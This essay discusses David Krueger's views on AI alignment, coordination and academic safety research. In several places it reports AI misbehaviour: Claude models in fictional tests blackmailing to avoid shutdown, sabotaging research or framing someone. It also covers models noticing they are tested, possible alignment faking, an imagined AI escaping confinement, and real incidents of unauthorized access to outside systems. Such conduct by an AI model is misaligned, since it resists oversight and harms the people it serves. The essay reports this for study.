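# David Krueger on The Inside View: academic alignment research, slowing AI, and safety work inside labs

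## The interview and the dispute behind it

David Krueger is a machine learning researcher who works on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge when Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View* published a long interview with him on 7 January 2023. Krueger was pessimistic that technical research alone could reduce the risk enough, and thought society would also have to be able to agree not to build or release some systems. Others who shared his worry had gone to work on safety inside the companies that build the most powerful AI. The underlying disagreement is about how far the problem is an engineering one, who should employ the engineers working on it, and whether AI development should slow down.

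### The two speakers

The podcast takes its name from a forecasting term. Forecasters take the inside view when they reason through the details of the case at hand, and the outside view when they look at how similar cases turned out. Trazzi wanted people to have a place to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI, so guests had to lay out their own picture of what might go wrong and why. The guests disagreed with one another. Connor Leahy had founded a company to work on alignment, while Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything a person can, is not a coherent concept. In the notes to a later episode of *The Inside View*, Trazzi explained that he sometimes invited people he disagreed with so that the AI community would talk more and coordinate better.

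Long recorded conversations matter more as evidence in this field than in most. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 safety experts to find out which strategic views they shared and which they disputed, because people had never written down many of the ideas and had only thought about them or discussed them over lunch at AI labs and coworking spaces.

Krueger came to the subject from mainstream machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He took his PhD at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, where his teachers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks on which nearly all current AI depends. In 2018 he interned with the safety team at DeepMind, so he had seen a large company's lab from the inside. He moved to Cambridge in 2021. By the time of the interview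 he had seven PhD students, and Trazzi (2023) noted in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* that Krueger did not expect them to follow a research agenda of his own.

His pessimism about technical solutions did not keep him from technical work. In a profile from his Cambridge years, the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he listed four main interests:

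- Foundation models, the large models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Krueger wanted to know whether such a model might start to act like an agent with goals although nobody had trained it to.
- Generalization, meaning what a system does in situations unlike the ones it learned from, and whether it does there what people intended.
- Reward modelling, in which researchers train one model to predict what people will approve of and then use its predictions to train another. He thought this among the most promising approaches in the short term.
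- Instrumental goals, the things a system may come to pursue because they help with something else. His example was a content recommendation system that manipulates its users.

In the same profile, he called the arrival of advanced AI an unprecedented problem of global coordination and said technical research might be important but would probably not be decisive. *David Krueger*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists education, outreach, governance and advocacy alongside research as ways he tries to reduce the risk of extinction. Advocacy later took up more of his career. He spent six months helping to establish the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. When Wright (2026) recorded a conversation with him in August 2026, he was at the University of Montréal and at Evitable,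 a nonprofit he had founded.

### What the conversation covered

The episode runs for 2 hours and 45 minutes, and much of it is technical. Trazzi and Krueger opened with takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They also discussed whether language models can learn about cause and effect, whether AI systems might repeatedly improve themselves, and how to define reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Five chapters, totaling 67 minutes, deal with strategy.

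| Start | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1:03:17 | Governance and coordination | 10 min |
| 1:13:26 | Krueger's research group and the existential safety community | 11 min |
| 1:24:13 | What the public thinks of alignment research | 12 min |
| 1:35:58 | How to get academics to work on alignment | 24 min |
| 2:20:06 | Safety-performance trade-offs | 10 min |

The chapter on academics is the longest in the episode. The last row concerns the safety-performance trade-off, a choice in which making a system safer also makes it less capable, slower to release or more expensive. Trazzi recommends the episode to listeners who want alignment research and refers those interested in governance to other guests, although much of what Krueger said was about governance.

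The public record of the interview consists of the recording, a transcript on Trazzi's website, a timestamped chapter list, and five excerpts that Trazzi posted on the forum LessWrong on the day of release. The excerpts contain Krueger's answers without the questions, so they do not show whether or where Trazzi objected.

Two of the five concern a technical puzzle. Some writers on LessWrong had imagined a superintelligent AI whose only contact with the world is a single yes-or-no question a day. In their story, the AI studies tiny rounding errors in its own hardware, works out from them what the outside world must be like, and plans an escape. Krueger had the opposite intuition, but he wanted researchers to test at what point a system can reconstruct the world, or at least narrow down the possibilities, from very limited data.

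He then described a case that should worry people who share his intuition. Suppose a household robot has never left the house. It may hold many models of how the outside world works, all consistent with what it has seen indoors, so it cannot tell which is right. Then it gets out, because it decides to explore or because somebody releases it, by mistake or on purpose. New observations soon rule out most of the models, and a system that understood only one narrow domain quickly becomes much more capable. So an AI could look harmless for a long while and then change fast, without the near-magical inference in the LessWrong story. Krueger offered this as a possibility and did not estimate how likely it was.

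### Alignment, existential safety and frontier labs

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because engineers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their goals, so a system may learn something its engineers did not intend. A company that wants to please its readers might train a recommendation system to get clicks, and the system might get them by changing what readers want. Some people use the word more broadly. Filan (2021), introducing the researcher Paul Christiano on the podcast AXRP, spoke of aligning machine learning systems with human interests. Under the narrow definition, a system that faithfully carries out a reckless company's intentions is aligned, even though it may be very bad for everyone else.

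Existential safety means keeping the risk of human extinction from AI, or of a comparably permanent disaster, very low. Krueger (2023) used the term for reducing the risk of extinction in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk he gave eleven months after the interview. Alignment can be assessed for a single system, but existential safety depends on all the powerful systems in the world and the people who use them. Even if one developer does everything right, the world may still not be existentially safe.

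Krueger used "the existential safety community" to mean people who work on AI mainly because of existential risk. Many of them were outside mainstream machine learning. He thought that the community and machine learning researchers understood and appreciated each other too little.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In January 2023 the obvious examples were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and all three were already doing safety research. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. Ethan Perez, another of Trazzi's guests, was at Anthropic, and Victoria Krakovna, whose episode came out five days after Krueger's, worked on AGI safety at DeepMind.

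### The winter of 2022–23

The interview appeared less than six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but Krueger and Trazzi may have recorded it before the release. Trazzi sometimes held episodes back for months (he recorded one in October 2022 and released it at the end of the following April), so it would be a mistake to read Krueger's remarks as a reaction to ChatGPT.

A different argument had been growing within the safety community. On 22 December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts and has surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of their field, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She described two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and destroys humanity. One is to try to prevent this by first building a powerful machine that takes control without destroying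 humanity. The other is to try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they would be. Grace called the second response a "basic and obvious thing worthy of at least consideration".

Grace had to plead for people even to consider slowing AI, which suggests that they had given the idea little thought. She had been Trazzi's guest some months before, and one chapter of her episode is titled "Why Slowing Down AI Is Taboo". Her account alone doesn't prove what a whole community thought. Still, the episode also discussed the worry that campaigning for a slowdown might do more harm than good, and Trazzi introduced the episode as Grace's answer to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had collected reasons against trying. By then, people were at least arguing openly about a slowdown. Krueger's remark that society must be able to decline some paths of development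 is part of that argument.

### Three separate questions

People often treat three questions as one: whether technical work is enough to make advanced AI safe, where people should do that work, and whether AI development should slow down. The plan to build a safe machine first helps explain why. Anyone who believes in that plan has to think that technical work can make the machine safe. They will want the best safety researchers at whichever lab is ahead, because that lab's machine is the one that will matter. They also have a reason to resist anything that holds the careful lab back while careless ones catch up. Within the plan, each belief supports the others, so criticism of one can feel like criticism of all three.

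But these questions depend on different things. Whether technical work is enough depends on how hard the problem is and whether people would use good solutions. Where to do the work depends on what each kind of institution offers researchers and requires of them. Universities and frontier labs are not the only options, since Christiano left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, which is neither. Whether to slow down depends on what more time would make possible, and on whether companies and governments could agree to slow down and keep to the agreement.

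An engineer on a frontier lab's alignment team could consistently favour both safety work inside labs and a slowdown. She might take the job because the lab has the largest models and she does not trust a safety method that nobody has tried on them. She might also think that her team needs several more years than the release schedule allows, and so welcome a law that made every lab wait, including her own. A critic could reply that her work makes the lab's products easier to sell and so speeds up the race she wants to slow. That is a serious objection about the effects of taking the job, but it does not show that her views are inconsistent. Grace herself described preventing dangerous machines as an "alternative or complementary" response.

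People have also combined the answers in unexpected ways. Krakovna did safety research at DeepMind and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works against large-scale technological risks. She and Trazzi spent part of their conversation on the option of not building AGI at all. Irina Rish was a professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, where Krueger had trained, but she explained to Trazzi why she did not want to slow AI progress. Holly Elmore, who organized protests for a pause, argued in a later episode that solving alignment in a short time is risky. Her argument for slowing down allows that technical work could succeed if it gets enough time.

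Krueger worked at a university and wanted people to be able to hold back from some kinds of development and deployment, but in the excerpts he did not say that safety researchers should leave the labs. He said that the people already convinced of the danger could not solve the problem by themselves, and that coordination on the scale he had in mind would need many supporters in academia and the wider world. His reason, given in the same answer, was that he did not think alignment would ever be good enough to make AI existentially safe.

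## Why Krueger thinks technical alignment will not be enough

Krueger made his case in pieces, partly in the interview and partly in later talks and conversations. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can keep improving alignment, but it is not the kind of problem that anyone finishes solving.
2. Existential safety sets a very high bar, and improved alignment will fall short of it.
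3. However much researchers learn, developers will still be able to gain performance by giving up some safety.
4. Competition pushes developers to make that choice.
5. So society must be able to decide that nobody builds or deploys certain systems.

The point about competition is only implicit in the excerpts that Trazzi published, and Krueger spelled it out later.

Krueger accepts two arguments that technical alignment will not be enough. If alignment cannot get good enough, even the most careful company cannot safely build the most powerful systems. If it can get good enough but only with trade-offs, careless or hard-pressed companies will do without it. Either argument alone would give him a reason for restraint, so a critic has to answer both.

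### Whether alignment can be solved

Krueger said he did not think alignment was a problem that could be solved. He may have meant only that the work can never be finished, which is also true of aviation safety. Planes still crash, but people fly because crashes are rare enough. His conclusion that technical alignment will not be enough also requires that progress in alignment level off before AI is safe enough, or come too slowly.

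His own research gives this view some support. In the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), he described two results from papers he had worked on. One showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one. For instance, a robot that practises fetching a cup from the left side of a table might learn to go left and ignore the cup. The other showed that arbitrarily small errors in the reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, can make that function unsafe to optimize. Both results show that alignment can fail in ways that are hard to rule out, but not that it must fail.

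Krueger's more recent statements are a little more cautious. In 2026 he told Mattila that researchers had no plan for solving alignment, safety testing or interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) in any known amount of time, even with an infinite budget. He said these problems might take decades, or might be effectively unsolvable for the kind of systems that companies now develop. This leaves open the possibility of aligning some other kind of system, or this kind given enough time.

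Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had also objected to talk of "solving" alignment. A reader quoted his 2022 essay in a comment on the interview. Karnofsky expected many alignment problems, for systems with different capabilities, and thought some systems might be very easy to align but not very powerful. In his view, developers should make a catastrophe as unlikely as they can in the setting where they deploy each system, and could then use that system to help find safety measures for more capable ones.

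Karnofsky and Krueger agree that alignment is never finished and that a lot depends on how companies behave. But Karnofsky thinks technical work could achieve more. If each generation of AI can do much of the research needed to align the next, progress may not stop where Krueger expects it to. Karnofsky's scenario is generous, though, because the leading company has good intentions and somewhere between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. A company with a rival two weeks behind would have much less chance to follow the plan.

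Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also wants AI to take over much of the research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he pointed out that people would first have to align the AI researcher, and that they might have to solve some of the hard problems themselves to do it. That work might also take more time than a race between companies allows.

Some researchers are much more optimistic than Krueger, who told Mattila that human extinction was more likely than not on the current trajectory. Quintin Pope told the interviewer Liron Shapira that alignment was basically solved. David Dalrymple, who until recently ran the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, has lowered his estimate of the chance of doom to 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Even 5% is a very high risk when the harm is the death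 of everyone.

### How high the bar is

In the excerpts, Krueger called the bar "really, really high" but did not put a number on it. For illustration, suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year, which adds up to about a 40% chance over fifty years. Cutting the annual risk to a tenth of that would be a great achievement, but it would still leave about a 5% chance. Engineers can study a plane crash to prevent the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

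If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2% however long people use AI. The total therefore depends on whether alignment improves faster than AI systems grow in power and number. Krueger's claim that researchers can do better and better doesn't establish whether it will.

Krueger also doubted that perfect alignment would be enough. In his December 2023 talk, he asked what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, a case that resembles a world in which AI faithfully serves whoever uses it. He could not imagine existing governance and norms coping, because people would start exploiting weaknesses they are not clever enough to exploit now. The result might look a bit like anarchy. He then asked what would happen if only OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, woke up a million times smarter. This resembles a world in which AI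 serves its developer, who gains extreme power over everyone else.

These thought experiments make a good case that alignment is not enough for a good future. They are weaker evidence about extinction, since humanity could survive in a badly governed world. Krueger conceded that norms might adapt if AI spread through society smoothly enough.

### Why Krueger worries most about development and deployment

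Krueger thought most of the risk came from how developers decide to build and release systems with whatever safety knowledge they have, rather than from the shortage of spending on safety research that many people fear. A company might know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour and still cut the tests short because a competitor is about to launch. More research would give the company better tests, but the company could cut those short for the same reason.

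Krueger said in the talk that safety involves trade-offs, and his main example was the delay from keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks or approves what an AI does. People in an organization may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI might take the next step in milliseconds. The faster AI gets, the more speed an organization gives up by waiting for people, so better technology makes the trade-off worse.

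Some researchers use "alignment tax" to mean what a developer gives up to make a system safe. Krueger hated the term because it implies that a developer who pays the tax will have an aligned system. Many of the sacrifices he had in mind are made to find out whether a system is safe, and a developer might make them and still not know.

He also described a "ditch of danger". Developers have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do anything useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable enough to sell while people still don't understand how it works and can't fully trust it. Partial success at alignment can therefore increase the danger for a while, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for safety researchers. Enough further progress would presumably get developers past this danger, but Krueger's high bar for alignment implies that they would need a great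 deal of it.

Krueger thinks developers are willing to accept existential risk because existential safety is a common good. Everyone benefits when a company makes its system less likely to kill everyone, but the company pays the whole cost. He imagined earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. With about eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A purely selfish developer would keep the money and consider only the risk to their own life.

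Krueger concluded that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. The odds in his example don't support that. If each gamble carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, developers would have to take about 700,000 separate gambles before the chance of disaster reached one half, or about 700 if the risk were one in a thousand. His conclusion therefore depends on developers accepting much worse odds than the ones he gave. They might accept them if they expect a competitor to release something equally dangerous anyway.

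In his 2026 conversations with Mattila, Krueger said many of these problems were more likely to have social causes than technical ones. An AI might ruthlessly pursue the wrong goal because its engineers made a mistake, as people often imagine, but he thought companies might also build such systems on purpose, for instance to maximize profit, because those systems would outcompete others. He summed up the pressure as adopt or die, since a business that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to one that hands those decisions to AI, and its own shareholders might even sue it.

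### An illustration with two firms

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Two imaginary firms each earn 5 and must decide whether to test their AI systems before release. Testing costs a firm 1. If only one firm skips the tests, it gets to market first and takes 2 from its rival. Each firm that skips also adds 1 to both firms' expected losses from accidents.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
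|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **Firm A skips** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better by 2 in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms skip and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both tested.

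Now suppose researchers halve the cost of testing. If both firms test, each gets 4.5, but a firm that skips testing while its rival tests still gets 6. If the rival skips, testing brings 1.5 and skipping brings 3. Skipping is still better, now by 1.5 in either case. Even if testing were free, skipping would be better by 1, because the firm would take 2 from its rival and lose only 1 to its own accidents.

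A penalty above 2 for skipping makes testing the better choice for each firm. With a penalty of 2.5, skipping brings 3.5 if the other firm tests and 0.5 if it skips, while testing still brings 4 and 1. Both firms then test, and each gets 4 instead of the 3 it got when both skipped. Enforcing the penalty requires regulation or a binding agreement, with some way to detect which firms skip.

The example leaves out time. If the firms face this choice every year, a firm that skips testing gains 2 in the first year, but its rival may respond by skipping from then on. The first firm then earns 1 less in every later year than if both had kept testing. After three such years it is worse off overall, so a patient firm may do better to keep testing even if there is no penalty for skipping. This reasoning requires each firm to see what the other does. It also fails if the first company to reach some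 level of AI wins for good, because then there are no later years of competition.

### What could shrink the trade-off

Krueger's opponents can reply that companies often have commercial reasons to make AI safer. A model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts is easier to sell. In the example, if testing costs 1, a firm spends as much on testing as it saves in its own accident losses, so the more profitable choice depends entirely on whether customers move toward the tested product or away from it. If they preferred the tested product, skipping the tests would no longer be more profitable.

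In the December 2023 talk, Krueger acknowledged that people had begun to talk about a negative alignment tax, meaning that alignment sometimes makes a product better, but he said this ignores many of the trade-offs, especially those involved in knowing that a system is safe. That seems right for the risks he cares about most. Customers soon notice if a chatbot insults them, but they can't tell a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

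Alignment might also become very cheap. In 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on fixes for ten alignment failures, and said that automated alignment training could soon become practical. But Anthropic measured success with tests that only approximate real misbehaviour, and did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks. Cheaper alignment training would help any developer who wants to use it, but the free-testing case suggests why that may not be enough when speed itself wins customers.

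Legal liability works more directly. Suppose a court makes a firm that skips tests pay its rival 1, the amount the rival loses from the firm's accidents. Skipping tests still leaves the firm better off by 1, so it will prefer to test only if it must also pay other victims more than 1. No court can collect damages after human extinction, so liability could reduce that risk only if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also help prevent extinction. Some probably do, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and watching what AI agents do on a company's computers.

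Krueger said only that the trade-offs would not "just go away", and none of these replies shows that they will. The replies do suggest that the trade-offs could become small for many ordinary products.

### What recent experiments show

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far alignment training carries over to new situations. They worked mainly with older Claude models that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down, and it can try blackmail. The other tests gave the model chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and averaged the results over the three tests. They measured the training data in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

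| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About the same amount, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In that training, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, which was quite unlike the tests. This training also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of these gains survived later training. These results are evidence against the view that alignment training can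 only teach a model to pass a particular test.

The same work shows that a good score can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that resembled the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its perfect score on misalignment tests hard to interpret.

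Researchers can learn little about very rare failures even from an honest perfect score. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3% in situations like those trials. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure, in situations like those the model will meet in use. A 1% rate of blackmail in a story also doesn't mean a 1% chance of catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues thought models were not yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic. But they said their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action, and they called the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

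Hubinger thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but this had reassured him little because people could still check what the models did, and misalignment usually showed in their written reasoning. He expected the hard part to come when AI does work too complex for people to judge, or when companies train it to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a business. An AI with goals of its own might then learn to look aligned to keep them. In early 2024 he had given training on long-term goals a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying possibility. Companies had done little of this training by then, so good behaviour in existing models was weak evidence about its effects.

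A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning could miss more. Lindsey also wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update gave no failure rates to compare with the 22% and 1% in *Teaching Claude Why*, but some of the misbehaviour that prompted the change had happened outside fictional dilemmas. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems.

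## Universities or frontier labs as the place for alignment research

Anthropic's own researchers ran most of the recent alignment experiments described above, because only they could retrain Claude models. When Krueger took the job at Cambridge, he knew a university would put him at this kind of disadvantage. He explained why he went anyway in *AI x-risk reduction*, a forum post he had published by March 2021.

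### Why Krueger chose a university

Krueger thought the main arguments for working in industry were good but not decisive. Companies have more resources, and they will probably build AGI, so an employee may be able to influence how they do it.

Krueger roughly estimated that a professor can produce about ten new researchers in five years, while someone in industry can produce about three. If every recruit trained others at the same rate, starting with one professor would give 121 researchers after ten years, and starting with one industry researcher would give 16. Real growth would be much slower, since most people who finish a PhD never run their own group. Even without this compounding, the difference between ten and three is large if his estimate is right.

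Krueger also thought that a professor could speak more freely and would be taken more seriously. Many academics regard employees of big technology companies as sell-outs, and the companies do not support many kinds of outspoken advocacy. They are especially unlikely to support regulation that threatens their core business, and he thought radical regulation was probably necessary. Tenure would give him protection that a company contract would not.

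Krueger expected his own technical research to make only a marginal difference. So his argument for universities depends more on whether they make concern about existential risk legitimate than on whether they produce the best alignment research. A professor with unremarkable experiments may still convince colleagues that the risk is real, even where a company researcher with excellent results might fail because people distrust the company.

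One reader disagreed with much of the post. They expected the field to grow mainly through good research that gives other people something to work on, and thought early research counts for more, which favours whichever institution is faster. But the reader found the argument about having a better platform persuasive.

Krueger conceded to another reader that someone working on the project that eventually builds transformative AI has more influence from inside it than from a university, although it is hard to know in advance which project that will be. He also agreed that timing matters. He expected academia to look like the clearly better choice for a new professor within five to ten years, and he accepted a figure of 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a PhD. For a student who took this advice in 2021, even 10 years have not yet passed.

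### Two communities that did not read each other

Krueger wanted wide support for restraint, which would have to include machine learning researchers, but for years they were hard to reach. He told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the academics' suspicion to what you feel when someone tries to recruit you to a religion.

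Krueger thought the existential safety community was partly to blame for this. For example, writers on LessWrong had treated it as settled that AI systems will be "rational agents", and established researchers who read this concluded that the writers were very confident and knew very little.

The community also made its work hard to find. In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger described several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. They would answer first that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, then that they did not know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy. He suggested that funders should insist on readable results. He added, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers to the area have to come and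 ask them about it.

Several readers objected to the effort this would take. One of them, who worked on alignment and neuroscience, estimated that writing for conferences would cut some people's useful research by half or more, and said that neuroscientists already read his blog posts. Others replied that he was unusually good at getting attention. One had shown LessWrong articles to machine learning researchers. Some had never heard of the authors and assumed there was a reason for that, while others could not judge an argument without mathematics or code. An easier option is to write a proper paper and post it publicly without peer review. That would address part of Krueger's complaint, although the author would get less criticism.

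I don't expect the problem to correct itself, because the author does the work of writing clearly while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

 

### How the Cambridge group worked

Krueger found the word "agenda" grandiose and told Trazzi that people at his level in machine learning more often speak of pursuing a few directions. When he set up the group, he looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be pleasant to work with, then waited to see what they came up with.

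Having seven students work on separate projects suits a field in which nobody knows which approach will work, since they can try more ideas than one professor. But separate projects will not produce a method that needs ten people and several years of engineering.

Krueger thought researchers should test their intuitions, including those behind the story of the AI that learns about the world from rounding errors. People who tell that story often assume the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, and then almost anything seems possible.

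But some limits on what a system can infer do not depend on its intelligence. If two possible worlds would give a system the same data, it cannot tell them apart. A chip that follows the standard rules of arithmetic makes the same rounding errors in Cambridge as on Mars, so a system may learn something about the chip from those errors, but not where it is. When the data do differ, each yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of equally likely worlds. Twenty such observations could be enough to identify one world among about a million, so this limit is not very reassuring.

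Experiments could show how close real systems come to that limit. For instance, researchers could simulate many worlds, show a model a narrow set of data from one, and measure how many of the others it can rule out. If larger models could rule out many more worlds from the same data, the story would deserve more credence than Krueger gave it.

### The mouse that ignored the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one of the group's papers, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a simple case in which the data leave two possibilities open. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The agents played simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so memorizing a few levels would not help. Each agent usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which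 took about 30 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

In one game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and then put it in random places for the test. The mouse still found its way through the mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The reward was correct throughout, but going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward in every training maze, so training did not favour the goal the researchers intended. They called the result goal misgeneralization and distinguished it from a capability failure, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. Goal misgeneralization can be more dangerous, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to do damage.

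The same thing happened in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | The mouse went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | The agent ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
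| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys, though only opening chests earned reward |

In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more reliably when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. The maze required a larger change. In an experiment Krueger proposed, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the researchers made that region larger and larger. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location had become unreliable.

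Another CoinRun test showed that it can be hard to tell what an agent has learned. One part of the network chose actions, and another, the critic, predicted future reward. The critic gave its highest ratings next to the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The two parts had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin.

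The researchers defined goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. On simulated paths in a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a wrong-goal path was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that imitated a capability failure. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

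Universities deserve only part of the credit for the paper. Its authors met through AI Safety Camp, a programme outside academia. The ideas for the cheese maze and the keys and chests came from posts on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Krueger joined after the first version was public, then helped with the definition and did much of the writing. A researcher at DeepMind ran the grid calculation. A leading machine learning conference published the paper in 2022. Krueger wanted this sort of exchange, in which a worry from the forums became an experiment that any machine learning researcher could repeat.

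### What later work found

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got the same result in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They also found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could cope with a coin anywhere in it.

The mouse goes for the corner less consistently than the original result suggests. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the original networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the upper right. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. The network seems to have learned both goals and to switch between them depending on the maze.

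They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing one number out of 32,768, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. But moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it they had not found.

Krueger co-wrote *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a possible remedy and begins by explaining why ordinary training fails. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each maze. An agent that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average score. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of that score, it may never correct the mistake. When the agent later meets mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere,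 the same mistake loses it almost all of the possible score.

Their alternative uses regret, the gap between an agent's score in a maze and the best score any agent could get there. A second program searches for mazes where regret is high and gives the agent more of them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is high in the mazes where the cheese has moved. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score after deployment will be within that margin of the best score, whatever mix of mazes it meets.

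In the corner maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked with even less. But in the keys and chests game, one of the more advanced methods did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score.

The proof also assumes that the designers can train the agent in the unusual situations and reward it correctly there. This is easy in the cheese example but much harder when the unusual situation is one where an AI could take control of a company's computers, or when people cannot tell whether the AI's work is good.

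### What a lab can offer

Almost any university can afford 30 GPU hours. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs. That many GPUs use 30 GPU hours in about a second. Universities cannot pay for training at that scale, and companies do not let outsiders freely inspect or retrain their best models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. But some company employees report having little more access than academics.

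Academic publishing is also slow relative to frontier AI research, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

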